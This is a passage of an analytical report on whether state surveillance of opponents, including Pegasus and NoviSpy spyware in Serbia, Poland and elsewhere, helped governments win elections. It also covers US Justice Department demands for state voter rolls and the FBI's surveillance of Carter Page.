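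Fidesz could also have contested a narrow defeat, but a lead of 15 or 20 points was too large to dispute. The party had spent months telling voters that Ukraine and Brussels were interfering on Tisza's behalf, and the *Citizen Election Report* points out that this claim would have served as grounds for challenging a close result. The institutions that would have heard the challenge were not neutral. In March and April the Constitutional Court repeatedly overturned Supreme Court rulings against public broadcasters that had treated the parties unequally.

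Henry's plan would also have mattered more in a tight contest. A party that loses its contact lists and internal messages in the last weekend can't easily remind supporters to vote, and two or three points of turnout would have changed some outcomes. The plan seems to have failed partly because Gundalf told his friend about it in the first week. If Fidesz had won narrowly anyway, Szabó would probably be on trial, the Constitution Protection Office would still have the copied disks, and the case would look like evidence that such methods work.

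Tisza also needed more than a majority, because Fidesz had written much of its political legacy into "cardinal laws", which only two-thirds of parliament can change, and had filled the courts and the presidency with its own people. Two-thirds is 133 seats, and Tisza won 141. In July the new parliament passed a constitutional amendment covering the presidency, the courts and the cardinal laws. OSW, a Polish research institute, calls it the most comprehensive change since Fidesz's constitution of 2011. With nine fewer seats, Magyar would still have become prime minister, but Fidesz could have blocked the amendment from opposition.

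## Other elections held under surveillance, 2018 to 2026

Six months after Hungarians voted Orbán out, Serbians voted out Aleksandar Vučić's party, even though somebody had put spyware on the phones of people campaigning against it. Poland's government had already lost power in 2023, and Zambia's in 2021, after similar reports. In Greece, India, Uganda and Venezuela, governments accused of watching their opponents stayed in office after the next elections. Some of these accusations rest on laboratory work and others on interviews with unnamed officials.

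### Forensic proof of spyware

Pegasus, the best-known spyware, comes from the Israeli company NSO Group. It can enter an iPhone through a "zero-click" attack, in which the owner doesn't have to open anything and sees no warning. An attack usually leaves some traces in the phone's logs, which record which programs ran, how much data they sent and when they crashed. Analysts look for program names, accounts and web addresses known from earlier attacks. Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto and Amnesty International's Security Lab do much of this work for activists and politicians, and they often check each other's findings.

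In European Western Balkans' *Surveillance scandal in Serbia* (2026), Citizen Lab's John Scott-Railton explains that his team checks phones for general signs of a break-in and for signs of particular spyware. The team has followed Pegasus since 2016, so a match is strong evidence of infection. Finding no match is much weaker evidence that a phone is clean, because phones overwrite old logs and Android phones keep fewer logs than iPhones.

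People often confuse different levels of proof, as happened in Serbia. In August 2026 twelve people went to the SHARE Foundation, a Serbian digital rights group, after Apple warned them that spyware had targeted their iPhones. One of their phones had a confirmed Pegasus infection, which Citizen Lab's *Pegasus Spyware Infection of Serbian Pro-Democracy Student Activist* (2026) dates to December 2025 and January 2026. For the other eleven, the only evidence was Apple's warning. SHARE Foundation's *Students and Opposition Politicians Targeted by Spyware* (2026) gives a total of 14 targets, which includes two other phones that carried a different program, NoviSpy.

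A spyware warning proves only that somebody tried to infect a phone, though Citizen Lab sensibly advises anyone who gets one to assume that the phone is infected. Rade Bajić, a former prosecutor who had investigated official corruption, received a warning on 13 August. Satter (2026), in *Two Serbian opposition figures targeted with spyware, research group says*, reports that neither he nor Citizen Lab could establish whether the attack had worked. *Campaigning Without the Paperwork* (2026), by the Serbian election observers CRTA, therefore goes too far in describing Pegasus infections on at least 14 phones as confirmed, when laboratories had confirmed only one.

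Proving who was behind an attack is even harder. NSO says it sells only to governments, and the servers that collect the stolen data are normally on the customer's premises. Scott-Railton says the most reliable record of who ordered an attack is the customer's own log, which outsiders are unlikely to see before a change of government.

NoviSpy is easier to trace to its operator, because the version that Amnesty found in 2024 sent stolen data to a server whose internet address belongs to Serbia's secret service, the Security Information Agency (BIA). Amnesty International's *Serbia* describes an activist who went to the agency's Belgrade office to talk about an attack on their organisation and left with NoviSpy on their phone. Amnesty recovered and decrypted what the program had captured, including screenshots of e-mail accounts and Signal messages.

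### Serbia, 2026

The student movement grew out of protests over the railway station in Novi Sad, where a canopy collapsed on 1 November 2024 and killed 16 people. Vučić had led the country as prime minister or president since 2014, as Bogdanovic recalls in *After More Than A Decade Of Vucic, What Comes Next For Serbia?*

Several of the known targets worked on elections. Jelena Kontić, who called herself the first victim of Pegasus in 2026, was active in "A Student in Every Village", the movement's field campaign, and thought she might have been targeted for this work. The targets also included Radomir Lazović, an opposition member of parliament. Six days before the vote, Citizen Lab's *Targeting Democracy* (2026) reported that Pegasus had infected the phone of Vladan Đokić, the rector of the University of Belgrade and a prominent supporter of the students.

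Only one case connects spyware to the ruling party's side of the campaign. TV Informer, a channel friendly to the party, read out a student's private Viber messages live, and SHARE then found NoviSpy on the phone they came from. Nobody has shown who passed the messages to the channel. CyberScoop reports SHARE's view that the signs point to the police or the secret service. *Large group of Serbian opposition, activist figures targeted with spyware* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the BIA called the allegations "nothing more than trivial sensationalism" and accused the people making them of serving foreign intelligence services.

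After the election, Oslobođenje's *Prisluškivanje i praćenje tužilaca i studenata* (2026), which reprints a BBC report, described a listening device in the lecture hall where law students held their meetings. The magazine *Radar* reported that the BIA had also monitored the magazine's journalists and the prosecutors investigating the railway project. The agency reportedly justified the monitoring as a response to espionage and continued it for most of 2026. According to *Radar*, the BIA's director, Vladimir Orlić, a former senior official of the ruling party, stopped the monitoring of the prosecutors on 29 October, four days after the party lost. The BIA denies all of these allegations.

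If *Radar* is right, the agency kept helping the ruling party long after Serbia's polls had turned against it, unlike the officer in the earlier example, who stops helping once a defeat looks likely. The agency's director came from the party and had less to gain by stopping, since he was likely to lose his job anyway.

The ruling Serbian Progressive Party had other advantages too. In its pre-election report, CRTA found that the government side received 96 per cent of the time that the main public television news gave to political actors, and that the state was about to pay out almost €1 billion in one-off cash to citizens. It also found that when the state pension fund and the post office distributed a letter from Vučić to pensioners and people on benefits, somebody collected telephone numbers and signatures without saying what they were for. CRTA found serious indications that the party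 was unlawfully holding the personal details of Bosnian citizens with Serbian passports to register them as voters.

Xinhua's *Serbia's student-led list wins parliamentary election with 140 seats* (2026) reports that on 25 October the Student List won 140 of the 250 seats and Vučić's list won 103, on a turnout of 68.8 per cent. Nearly complete returns in the Government of Serbia's *Latest RIK data* show a 13-point lead. International observers heavily criticised the campaign for misuse of state resources and pressure on voters, but ODIHR's *Election observation mission* (2026) also records that candidate registration was inclusive and that voting and counting went well in the vast majority of polling stations observed.

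The party chose to call this election with more than a year left in parliament's term, though under pressure from the protests. As in Hungary, spying on campaign organisers did not show the party what voters thought, and it lost clearly. Aleksandar Đorđević, who ran the BIA from 2013 to 2017 and has since fallen out with Vučić, told the BBC that the government "collapsed under its own weight" and predicted that the agency would probably collapse with it, as Slobodan Milošević's secret service did (Rakic 2026, *Former BIA chief*).

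The handover has been slow. The new parliament first met on 17 November, according to Euronews' *Serbia's students enter parliament after historic vote ousted Vučić* (2026), and Kleinschmidt (2026), in *Machtwechsel in Serbien*, blames Vučić for the delay. Парламентская газета's *«Студенческий список» объяснил задержку формирования нового кабмина Сербии* (2026) reported on 6 December that the students said forming a government takes time and shouldn't be rushed. The delay also gives the outgoing government more opportunity to lose the Pegasus logs, which Scott-Railton urged the authorities in September to preserve immediately.

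### Poland, 2019 to 2023

Krzysztof Brejza ran the 2019 parliamentary campaign of the Civic Coalition, the main opposition to Poland's governing Law and Justice party (PiS). Citizen Lab found that his phone was hacked with Pegasus 33 times between April and October that year, and Amnesty independently confirmed the hacking. During the campaign, PiS-controlled state television broadcast doctored versions of text messages from his phone.

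The evidence about who operated the spyware is better for Poland than for most countries. Poland's Central Anticorruption Bureau (CBA) bought Pegasus with money from a fund meant for crime victims. Jarosław Kaczyński, the leader of PiS, admitted in January 2022 that the services had it, but denied that they had used it against the opposition's campaign. After PiS lost power, the new prosecutor general told parliament that the services had used Pegasus against 578 people between 2017 and 2022.

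PiS won the 2019 election by 43.6 per cent to 27.4, a lead too large to be explained by reading one man's messages. But it won only 235 of the 460 seats in the lower house, five more than half, and lost control of the Senate. A small gain from the hacking could therefore have decided whether PiS governed alone, and there is no way to show whether it did.

In 2023 PiS again came first, with 35.4 per cent, but three opposition groups together won 248 seats and formed a government. PiS seems to have fought that campaign largely without Pegasus, since only nine of the 578 targets date from 2022, compared with 140 in 2019 and 161 in 2020. It had won the 2019 election while the tool was in use, and its candidate won the presidency in 2020, by only two points. Poland is therefore better evidence that the effects of surveillance don't last than that surveillance fails.

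The inquiries have been slow and are still incomplete. Rzeczpospolita's *Zarzuty dla trzech osób z CBA ws. Pegasusa* (2026) reports that prosecutors, who opened their investigation in April 2024, charged one serving and two former CBA officers in June 2026. The officers are accused of spying on a lawyer without a court's consent and hiding this in their paperwork, according to Zielińska's *Szpiegowali adwokata Pegasusem bez zgody sądu i ukrywali to w dokumentach* (2026). All three deny guilt. Wirtualna Polska's *Afera Pegasusa. Były komendant główny policji z zarzutami* (2026) reports that a former national police chief also faced charges in the Pegasus investigation in late November.

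Parliament's committee of inquiry presented its report in October. Seven years after Brejza's phone was hacked, Polish courts have still not settled whether evidence obtained with Pegasus is lawful. Rzeczpospolita's *Czy Pegasus jest legalny?* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court was considering the question, but the judge in charge retired and the case has to start again.

### Zambia and Uganda

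In August 2019 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that employees of the Chinese telecoms company Huawei had helped security officials in Zambia and Uganda spy on government critics. In Zambia they allegedly got into the phones and Facebook pages of bloggers who ran an opposition news site, and helped the police find and arrest them. In Uganda they allegedly helped officials read a WhatsApp group belonging to Bobi Wine, a singer who had become the main challenger to President Yoweri Museveni. The police then broke up a rally he was planning and arrested him and dozens of supporters.

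Huawei denied all this, and the newspaper found no evidence that the company's executives in China knew about it. The accounts are weaker than the Polish and Serbian evidence because they rest on interviews with security officials rather than on traces from the phones. But Zambia's ruling party told the newspaper that Huawei technicians were helping it combat opposition news sites.

The two countries are worth comparing because the alleged help was similar but the elections ended differently. In Zambia, President Edgar Lungu lost to Hakainde Hichilema in August 2021 by about 59 per cent to 39. Zambia had defaulted on its foreign debt the year before. The campaign was far from fair. Police had held Hichilema for four months on a treason charge in 2017, soldiers were on the streets, and internet providers restricted WhatsApp on election day until a court intervened. But Hichilema was on the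 ballot, and a coalition of church groups checked the count against its own sample of polling stations. Lungu first complained that violence had made the vote unfair in three provinces, then conceded.

In Uganda, Museveni officially won the January 2021 election by 58 per cent to Wine's 35. Two months earlier, security forces had killed at least 54 people in protests over one of Wine's arrests. The government shut down the internet before the vote, which made it very hard for Wine's agents to send in results from polling stations, and soldiers surrounded his house for eleven days afterwards. Museveni officially won again in January 2026, by 72 per cent to 25. The internet was shut down once more, Museveni's son commanded the army, and another veteran opponent, Kizza Besigye, was in prison.

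Nobody outside the government can say whether most Ugandans wanted Museveni to stay in office in either year. Whatever officials learned from Wine's messages in 2018, they had much cruder methods available by the time people voted.

### Greece and India

In September 2021, Nikos Androulakis, a member of the European Parliament and a candidate to lead PASOK, Greece's third-largest party, received a text message with a link to the spyware Predator. He didn't click on it, and the European Parliament's technicians found the message in a routine check the following summer. The phone contained evidence only of an attempted infection.

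In a separate operation at about the same time, Greece's National Intelligence Service (EYP), which reported to the prime minister's office, did tap his phone, with a prosecutor's approval. The tap ended soon after he became party leader that December. When it came to light in August 2022, the head of the service and the prime minister's chief aide resigned. Prime Minister Kyriakos Mitsotakis said the tap had been lawful but politically unacceptable, and that he hadn't known about it. His government denies ever using Predator.

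Eighty-seven people received Predator spyware messages, and Greece's intelligence service, the EYP, had also tapped nearly a third of them. An overlap that large is hard to attribute to chance, but a Supreme Court prosecutor concluded in 2024 that there was no evidence linking state agencies to the spyware. In February 2026 an Athens court convicted four people linked to Intellexa, which marketed Predator, but the verdict did not establish who chose the targets. Their sentences are suspended while they appeal.

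Mitsotakis's New Democracy party won the June 2023 election with 40.6 per cent of the vote, against 17.8 per cent for the left-wing party Syriza. PASOK, whose leader had been a target of the surveillance, rose from 8 per cent in 2019 to nearly 12. No stolen material is known to have played a part in the campaign. Voters had known about the scandal for ten months, and most of the government's previous voters backed it again.

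In India, the best forensic evidence concerns Prashant Kishor, an election strategist who had helped an opposition party defeat Prime Minister Narendra Modi's Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) in West Bengal's state election in spring 2021. Amnesty found Pegasus active on his phone that summer. Two numbers belonging to Rahul Gandhi, then the most prominent opposition leader, were on a leaked list of possible targets apparently selected by NSO's customers. Nobody examined his phones, and being on the list does not prove that they were attacked.

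The Indian government has neither confirmed nor denied using Pegasus. Ministers told parliament that India's legal safeguards make unlawful surveillance impossible, and government lawyers told the Supreme Court that discussing which software the state uses would harm national security. The court appointed its own technical committee, which reported in 2022 that it had found malware on five of the 29 phones it examined but could not say that any of it was Pegasus. The chief justice said the government had not cooperated. In October 2023 Apple sent warnings to several opposition politicians, and the government replied that the warnings were vague and had gone to people in about 150 countries. Judges said in 2025 that a state may own spyware, and that the question is whom the state uses it on.

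Investigators arrested two opposition chief ministers in the months before India's 2024 general election, which probably did more visible damage to the opposition than any phone hacking. The government says its agencies acted independently. The ruling BJP still fell from 303 seats to 240 and needed its allies to keep a majority in the 543-seat lower house.

### Venezuela, 2024

Two decades after officials used the Maisanta list against petition signers, Venezuela's government had far greater means of surveillance. The Spanish company Telefónica disclosed that in 2021 it intercepted more than 1.5 million of its Venezuelan lines at the authorities' request, affecting over a fifth of its customers there. This is evidence of mass monitoring, but it does not show how much of the information went to the ruling party or whether anyone could listen to so many calls.

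The authorities kept the opposition's first two choices off the ballot without relying on surveillance. They barred María Corina Machado, who had won the opposition's primary with more than 90 per cent of the vote, from holding office, and then prevented her chosen substitute from registering. The opposition's candidate was instead Edmundo González, a little-known retired diplomat.

Venezuelan voting machines print a tally sheet when voting ends, and party witnesses are entitled to a copy. On 28 July 2024 opposition volunteers collected these copies, scanned them and put them online. The sheets covered more than 80 per cent of the machines and showed González winning by about 67 per cent to 30. The electoral council declared President Nicolás Maduro the winner by 52 to 43 and never published results by polling station. The Carter Center, which had observers in the country, said it could not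 verify the official result and that the election had not met international standards.

The margins in the two sets of figures differ by about 46 points, far more than a government could gain by reading messages or targeting voters. The opposition had the better data this time because it had recorded the votes at polling stations, but Maduro stayed in power despite this proof that he had lost.

Maduro survived because the courts endorsed the result and the armed forces stood by him. Surveillance then became more useful to him. He invited citizens to report protesters through VenApp, an app built for complaints about public services, and security forces arrested about 2,000 people in the following weeks. In Przeworski's model, the arrests lowered what the losers could expect from a revolt. González fled to Spain in September 2024, and Maduro began a new term in January 2025.

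On 3 January 2026 American forces attacked Caracas, seized Maduro and flew him to New York to face criminal charges. His vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over as acting president, so the party that had lost the July 2024 vote stayed in power.

### What separated the governments that lost from those that stayed

| Election | Evidence of surveillance | Control of candidates | Control of the count | Security forces | Outcome |
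|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland 2023 | Proved for 2019, little sign of it by 2023 | None | None | Accepted the result | Lost |
| Zambia 2021 | Reported, no forensics | Rival once jailed, but free to stand | Independent check | Accepted the result | Lost |
| Serbia 2026 | Proved on at least four phones | None | Mostly positive reports | Accepted the result | Lost |
| Greece 2023 | Phone tap admitted, spyware attempt proved | None | None | Not tested | Won |
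| India 2024 | Proved on a strategist's phone, operator unknown | Some rivals arrested | None shown | Not tested | Won with allies |
| Uganda 2021 and 2026 | Reported, no forensics | Rivals arrested or in prison | Yes | Loyal to the president | Stayed, true result unknown |
| Venezuela 2024 | Mass phone interception | Main rival barred | Yes | Loyal to the president | Stayed after losing |

Surveillance can't distinguish the governments that lost from those that stayed in office, because every country in the table was included for having it. If anything, the forensic evidence is strongest where governments lost. Control of the vote count distinguishes them better, since both governments that had it stayed in office, compared with two of the five that didn't. This is weak evidence because there are only seven cases. If control of the count had no effect, both of those governments would still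 be among the four that stayed in office about 29 per cent of the time by chance.

The comparison is slightly better without the governments that voters seem to have wanted. Greece's government was popular, and India's ruling party, though weakened, was still by far the largest. Neither case shows whether surveillance can save a government that has lost the voters, and nor does Uganda's, where the true result is unknown. Of the remaining four governments, all of which clearly lost a vote, three left office, and the one that stayed controlled both the vote count and the army. Including Hungary's would make it four out of five.

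The table can't show which of those two controls mattered more, because the same two countries have both. The controls also reinforce each other, since a government that announces a false result needs soldiers who will defend it.

The columns are not independent of surveillance either. Venezuela's military counterintelligence service spies on the country's own officers, and Reuters reported in 2019 that Cuban advisers had helped reshape it for that purpose. If officers stay loyal partly because they fear informers in the barracks, surveillance did help keep Maduro in power through the army, an effect that studies of opposition phones would miss. Evidence of this kind is scarce everywhere, because officers caught plotting can rarely publish forensic reports on how they were watched.

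The seven cases are also a poor sample of elections. Researchers hear about spyware mainly when Apple sends out warnings, as ThePrint reported it did in 110 countries in August 2026. A state that taps phones at the exchange, or watches people who use cheap Android phones, is much less likely to appear in the sample. Inquiries also tend to follow a ruling party's defeat, as in Mexico and Taiwan, so the evidence for Poland includes charges and a parliamentary report, while the evidence for Uganda is a newspaper story.

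The pattern in the table also depends on the choice of countries. The table could have included Mexico as another loss. Attackers sent Pegasus links to Ricardo Anaya, a leading opponent of the governing PRI, in 2016, and the PRI's presidential candidate came third in 2018 with 16 per cent. Thailand would not fit the pattern. Citizen Lab found Pegasus on the phones of at least 30 activists and their supporters there, most of them involved in the protests of 2020 and 2021. In May 2023 the parties of the former coup leaders won only 76 of the 500 elected seats, in a count that few people disputed. They were back in government by September, because a Senate appointed by the generals could block the winning party's candidate for prime minister.

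## Voter records and criminal investigations in the United States and Turkey

Besides using spyware in secret, governments can get personal information openly by demanding records, issuing subpoenas or opening criminal cases, and challengers have none of these powers. Since 2025 the US Justice Department has used these powers to seek the states' voter records. Under presidents of both parties, American investigators have also collected information on politicians from the opposing party. Turkish prosecutors have jailed the president's strongest rival.

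### The files and the demands

In the United States, the states register voters, and the federal government has never had a national voter list. In spring 2025, the Justice Department began asking states for their complete voter rolls. At least 48 states and Washington, D.C. have received these requests, according to the *Tracker of Justice Department Requests for Voter Information* (2025) from the Brennan Center, a policy institute that opposes the requests.

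Campaigns already buy the public version of voter lists. The unredacted version adds birth dates, driver's licence numbers and parts of Social Security numbers, which every state's laws protect from disclosure (Clinger, 2025, *Can the Federal Government Force States to Hand Over Citizens’ Voter Information*). A licence number is valuable because it lets a computer find the same person in another database, such as tax or immigration records, though it reveals almost nothing about how that person will vote.

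The Justice Department intended to use SAVE (Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements), a Department of Homeland Security database originally meant for checking whether immigrants qualified for public benefits. The administration overhauled it in 2025, adding Social Security records and people born in the United States and allowing users to search in bulk, according to CBS News' *Judge blocks Trump administration's overhauled database of Americans' personal information*. In March 2026 the acting head of the Justice Department's voting section told a court in Rhode Island that the department planned to run the voter rolls through SAVE. By then officials had worked on the plan for nearly a year while hiding it from courts and Democratic election officials, according to internal messages that CNN obtained and Sneed reported in *Internal documents shed light on Trump’s crusade to vet state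 voter rolls*. The White House followed their progress.

At least 16 states, all won by Donald Trump in 2024, handed over their complete lists. The department sued 30 states and Washington, D.C., for refusing. Those 30 include six of the seven most contested states in 2024, where a voter list would be most useful to a campaign. They also include Republican strongholds such as Utah, Idaho and West Virginia, so the refusals weren't simply partisan.

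### The department's case and the states' case

The department's argument starts from two federal laws that the attorney general enforces. The National Voter Registration Act of 1993 requires most states to make reasonable efforts to remove people who have died or moved from their voter lists, and the Help America Vote Act of 2002 requires states to keep a computerised list. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of the California case, *United States v. Weber*, the department argues that it can't check a state's work from a redacted list and that federal law overrides state privacy law. The first argument has some force, because two entries for "Maria Garcia" may be one woman registered twice or two different women, and a birth date usually shows which.

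The department also relies on Title III of the Civil Rights Act of 1960, which requires election officials to keep voting records for 22 months and show them to the attorney general on demand. In *Defendants reply in support of their motion to dismiss* (2026), the Justice Department argues that all three laws permit the requests and that it has not broken the Privacy Act. Supporters add that people need to trust the rolls. "Without clean voter rolls, you don't really have a fundamentally strong election system," one told the Washington Examiner in *Why Trump’s push for state voter rolls matters*. They can also point out that many states already share similar data with each other through the non-profit ERIC to find people who have moved.

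The states reply that the Constitution's Elections Clause leaves federal elections to them unless Congress changes the rules, and that Congress made them responsible for keeping the voter lists. Most offered the department the public version of their lists. They must also obey their own privacy laws, and an official who breaks those laws to satisfy a federal request may be sued in that state. Common Cause (2026), an advocacy group that sued the department, argues that no federal statute authorises what it calls a surveillance and purging operation, and that the department is taking over decisions about eligibility that belong to the states.

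Mississippi, South Dakota and Tennessee handed over their files but refused to sign the department's memorandum on how it would use them. South Carolina signed a version that requires the state itself to confirm that a voter is ineligible before removing them from the rolls.

### What the judges decided

The Justice Department has lost every voter data suit that a judge has decided. ProPublica's *How Judges Eviscerated Trump’s DOJ Voter Data Lawsuits* (2026) covers the first 26 rulings, by eight Trump appointees, four George W. Bush appointees and 14 appointees of Democratic presidents.

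The department relied mainly on the two election laws in its first seven suits. Judges found that these laws require states to keep accurate lists but don't entitle the department to a copy that includes voters' private details. Lance Walker, a Trump appointee in Maine, called the department's defence of its claim to such a copy "halfhearted".

The other 19 suits relied on Title III, which Congress passed because Southern officials were destroying or hiding papers that would have proved they were keeping Black people off the rolls. Judges held that it covers documents that officials receive from voters, such as registration forms, and not a database that the state compiles itself. They also found that the department hadn't properly explained why it wanted the records, which the law requires it to do. In Maryland, Judge Stephanie Gallagher pointed out that Title III makes it a crime to alter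 the records it covers. On the department's reading, an official would therefore break the law by removing a dead voter, even though election laws require states to update their lists constantly.

The judges' doubts about the department's honesty may matter for longer. American courts normally presume that government lawyers are telling the truth about an agency's purposes. In Oregon, Judge Mustafa Kasubhai wrote that this presumption "no longer holds".

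By 10 November judges had dismissed 28 of the 31 suits, most recently the one against Delaware (Childers, *DOJ ends winless in voter roll crusade*, 2026). Oklahoma settled and gave up its list, and the cases against Hawaii and Idaho are on hold until the appeals court for the western states rules on California and Oregon. The Sixth Circuit, the only appeals court to have ruled by mid-October, upheld the dismissal in Michigan (State Democracy Research Initiative, *Tracker*, 2026). The Justice Department has appealed most of the other dismissals, and the Supreme Court could still reverse them.

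Common Cause's suit went further by challenging the policy itself. On 9 October 2026 a federal judge in Washington struck the policy down nationwide, ruling that it exceeded the department's authority, was arbitrary, and violated the Privacy Act and the Paperwork Reduction Act, which regulates how agencies collect information from the public. The ruling also bars the department from using files that states had volunteered as part of the programme, according to *Federal judge shuts down Trump DOJ’s nationwide voter roll crusade* (Rivas, 2026), published by Democracy Docket, an outlet that openly opposes the administration.

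The ruling came late for those states. Internal correspondence from the summer of 2026, cited by the Brennan Center, confirmed that the Justice Department was passing voter records to Homeland Security, whose agents were using them for immigration enforcement. A judge can order an agency to stop using the records, but checking that nobody kept a copy is much harder.

### SAVE and the November midterms

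States could use the enlarged SAVE without being sued by the department. By May 2026 it had checked at least 67 million registrations, mostly from Republican-controlled states, and flagged tens of thousands of people as possible noncitizens or as dead, according to the Associated Press' *Critics fear a midterm purge* (2026). Some states gave flagged people a month to prove that they were eligible to vote, and others suspended them immediately.

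Noncitizens on the voter rolls are rare. Friedman and Orey's *Evaluating How the USCIS SAVE System Performs in Practice* (2026) reports that Utah checked more than 2 million records and found 27 noncitizens and another 25 likely ones. SAVE also makes mistakes. *After DHS flagged possible noncitizen voters* (News From The States, 2026) reports an examination in which 22 per cent of the people the system flagged turned out to be citizens. Nissenbaum's *Disputed federal tool used to check voter citizenship is unreliable* (2026) describes the same research as finding SAVE valuable for a first check, which seems fair as long as someone checks the results again.

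If SAVE flagged 50,000 living people among those 67 million, and 22 per cent of those flagged were citizens, a state with 5 million registered voters would have roughly 800 wrongly flagged citizens. Even if the state removed all of them and all supported the same party, this would change almost no statewide result. But George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. The errors probably affect naturalized citizens most, because their federal records are the most likely to be outdated.

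A government can also use its records to decide who may vote, which is a different way to gain an advantage from better campaigning, pressure on rivals or fear. In Hungary, someone did this by signing people up for a minority register without their knowledge. The government does not need to know anyone's politics to benefit, only which groups tend to vote against it. Intent is much harder to prove in these cases, because removing ineligible voters is legitimate and necessary.

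In June 2026 a district judge struck down the enlarged SAVE for breaking the legal limits on sharing data between agencies, and in September the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend that ruling. On 25 September the Supreme Court suspended the ruling while the appeal continues (docket of *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters*, 2026). Three justices dissented. The government had argued that the groups had no right to sue because they hadn't shown that the system would harm their members.

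The victory came too late to change much in November, because federal law forbids states to carry out systematic purges in the 90 days before a federal election. News From The States' *Trump thwarted in hunt for rare noncitizen voters as midterms near* (2026) concluded five weeks before the vote that the campaign had not produced purges large enough to affect the midterms. The Supreme Court has agreed to hear an Arizona case that could narrow the 90-day ban, according to Michigan Public's *A federal law bans late voter roll purges* (2026).

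In mid-October the Justice Department sued to make California set aside about 20,000 ballots that it said belonged to possible noncitizens, until someone had checked the voters' status. California said the list was out of date and included legitimate voters, and the federal judge in the case agreed. On 2 November, the day before the election, the Supreme Court refused to intervene (Gooding, 2026, *Supreme Court rejects Trump's demand to set aside California ballots*). Within hours another judge, Tanya Chutkan, barred the government from sending such lists to more states or telling states to act on them (Knutson, 2026, *In victory for voters, judge orders Trump administration to stop challenging votes*). The department dropped the California suit three days after the election because officials were already mixing the disputed ballots with the rest. It promised to pursue suspected violations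 through other cases (Riddle, 2026, *US Justice Department drops bid*).

California was counting about 14 million ballots, so about one in 700 was disputed. Spread evenly over the state's 52 congressional districts, the disputed ballots would come to about 385 in each, and in 2024 a Democrat won one of those districts by 187 votes. Setting them aside could have delayed or changed the result of a very close House race.

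Republicans lost heavily in November, and Democrats won control of Congress. There is no sign that the voter records saved Republicans any seats. Some naturalised citizens may have stayed home because they feared an investigation, but nobody has measured how many. Trump's officials have promised to keep pursuing noncitizen voters in 2027, according to Votebeat's *Trump and his allies lost on Election Day* (2026).

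Election officials also had reasons to be afraid. In July Harmeet Dhillon, who runs the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division, warned them in a letter that anyone who knowingly kept noncitizens on the rolls "could be subject to criminal liability" (Spotlight PA, 2026). The FBI used a search warrant and a subpoena to obtain records of the 2020 election in Georgia and Arizona, and the administration has sought the names of everyone who worked on that election in Fulton County, Georgia. Investigators may have a legitimate reason to want witnesses' names, but the request will probably make it harder to recruit volunteers for the next election.

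The prosecutions have amounted to little. In Minnesota, agents subpoenaed records on about 130 people and referred one for prosecution, according to an e-mail from the second most senior federal prosecutor there, quoted in *Inside Trump’s Failed Hunt For Noncitizen Voters* (Fifield, 2026).

### The surveillance of Carter Page

Republicans' distrust of federal investigators comes partly from the FBI's surveillance of Carter Page, who had been a foreign policy adviser to Trump's campaign. In October 2016, under a Democratic president and soon after Page left the campaign, the FBI got a secret court's permission to intercept his communications because it suspected that he was working with Russia. The court renewed the order three times, extending it to September 2017, but prosecutors never charged Page with a crime.

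In December 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general, Michael Horowitz, who investigates the department independently, published a review of the case. He found that the FBI had enough information to meet the department's low threshold for opening its wider inquiry into the campaign. He found no documents or testimony showing that political bias had influenced that decision. But he found at least 17 significant errors and omissions in the applications to monitor Page. The FBI had not told the court that Page had previously given the Central Intelligence Agency information about his Russian contacts. An FBI lawyer later altered an e-mail to say that Page had not been a source for the agency, and pleaded guilty to doing so.

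The applications relied heavily on reports by Christopher Steele, a former British intelligence officer, whose work Hillary Clinton's campaign and the Democratic Party had paid for through intermediaries. Steele's main source contradicted parts of the reports in an interview with agents in January 2017, but the FBI did not tell the court. The Justice Department later accepted that the last two of the four orders had lacked sufficient evidence.

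The courts therefore authorised the surveillance, but on applications that misled them. Many Republicans believe that the errors were deliberate. Horowitz did not establish that, but he said the people responsible had given him no satisfactory explanations. John Durham, a special counsel who reviewed the affair for the Justice Department, concluded in 2023 that the FBI should not have opened a full investigation. Horowitz's office later checked applications to monitor other people and found errors in all 25 for which the FBI still had the supporting file, which points towards carelessness. Most were minor, unlike those in Page's case, but they show that the court had been relying on sloppy work for years.

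No evidence has emerged that anything the FBI intercepted reached Clinton's campaign. The FBI is known to have used research that her campaign paid for in a court application against an adviser to Trump's campaign. This gave the Democrats little help before the vote, because the public learned of the court order only in April 2017. But eleven days before the election, which Trump won, the FBI's director, James Comey, told Congress that agents were examining new e-mails in an investigation of Clinton.

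### Lawmakers' phone records

In 2022 the FBI opened an investigation, which it called "Arctic Frost", into the attempt to overturn the 2020 election. Special counsel Jack Smith took it over that November. In October 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, published a document showing that investigators had obtained the phone records of eight Republican senators and one Republican congressman in 2023. Later releases added other names.

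The records covered 4 to 7 January 2021, the days around the attack on the Capitol. They showed which numbers the lawmakers' phones had connected with, when and for how long, but not what anyone had said. Smith's team got them with grand jury subpoenas, which a prosecutor can issue without showing a judge any evidence, though a judge signed orders forbidding the phone companies to tell the lawmakers about the subpoenas.

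Smith's lawyers say collecting the records was lawful, proper and within department policy. Trump and his allies had phoned lawmakers during those days to ask them to delay certifying Joe Biden's victory, so investigators had an obvious reason to find out who had called whom. Republicans reply that the Constitution specially protects the legislative work of members of Congress, and that the members had no chance to invoke this protection because the collection was secret. They also point out that Trump was already running against Biden again when prosecutors asked for the records. Grassley has called the investigation arguably worse than Watergate.

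The comparison with Nixon's wiretaps doesn't fit the evidence so far. The wiretaps his White House ordered picked up conversations, and summaries went to an aide who handled politics. Nobody has shown that the lawmakers' phone records Smith obtained left the investigation for the White House or Biden's campaign. The complaint about secrecy is stronger because it doesn't depend on anybody's motives. Any prosecutor, honest or corrupt, could have obtained the same records in the same way without the lawmakers knowing.

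Democrats have a similar complaint about Trump's first term. While investigating leaks of classified information in 2017 and 2018, the Justice Department secretly obtained communications records of two Democratic congressmen, Adam Schiff and Eric Swalwell, and 43 congressional staff from both parties. They too learned of it years later. Michael Horowitz, the department's inspector general, reported in December 2024 that it had no policy at the time requiring senior officials to approve such requests for lawmakers' records. He did not find that the career prosecutors had acted for political reasons.

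### Inquiries into the present administration's opponents

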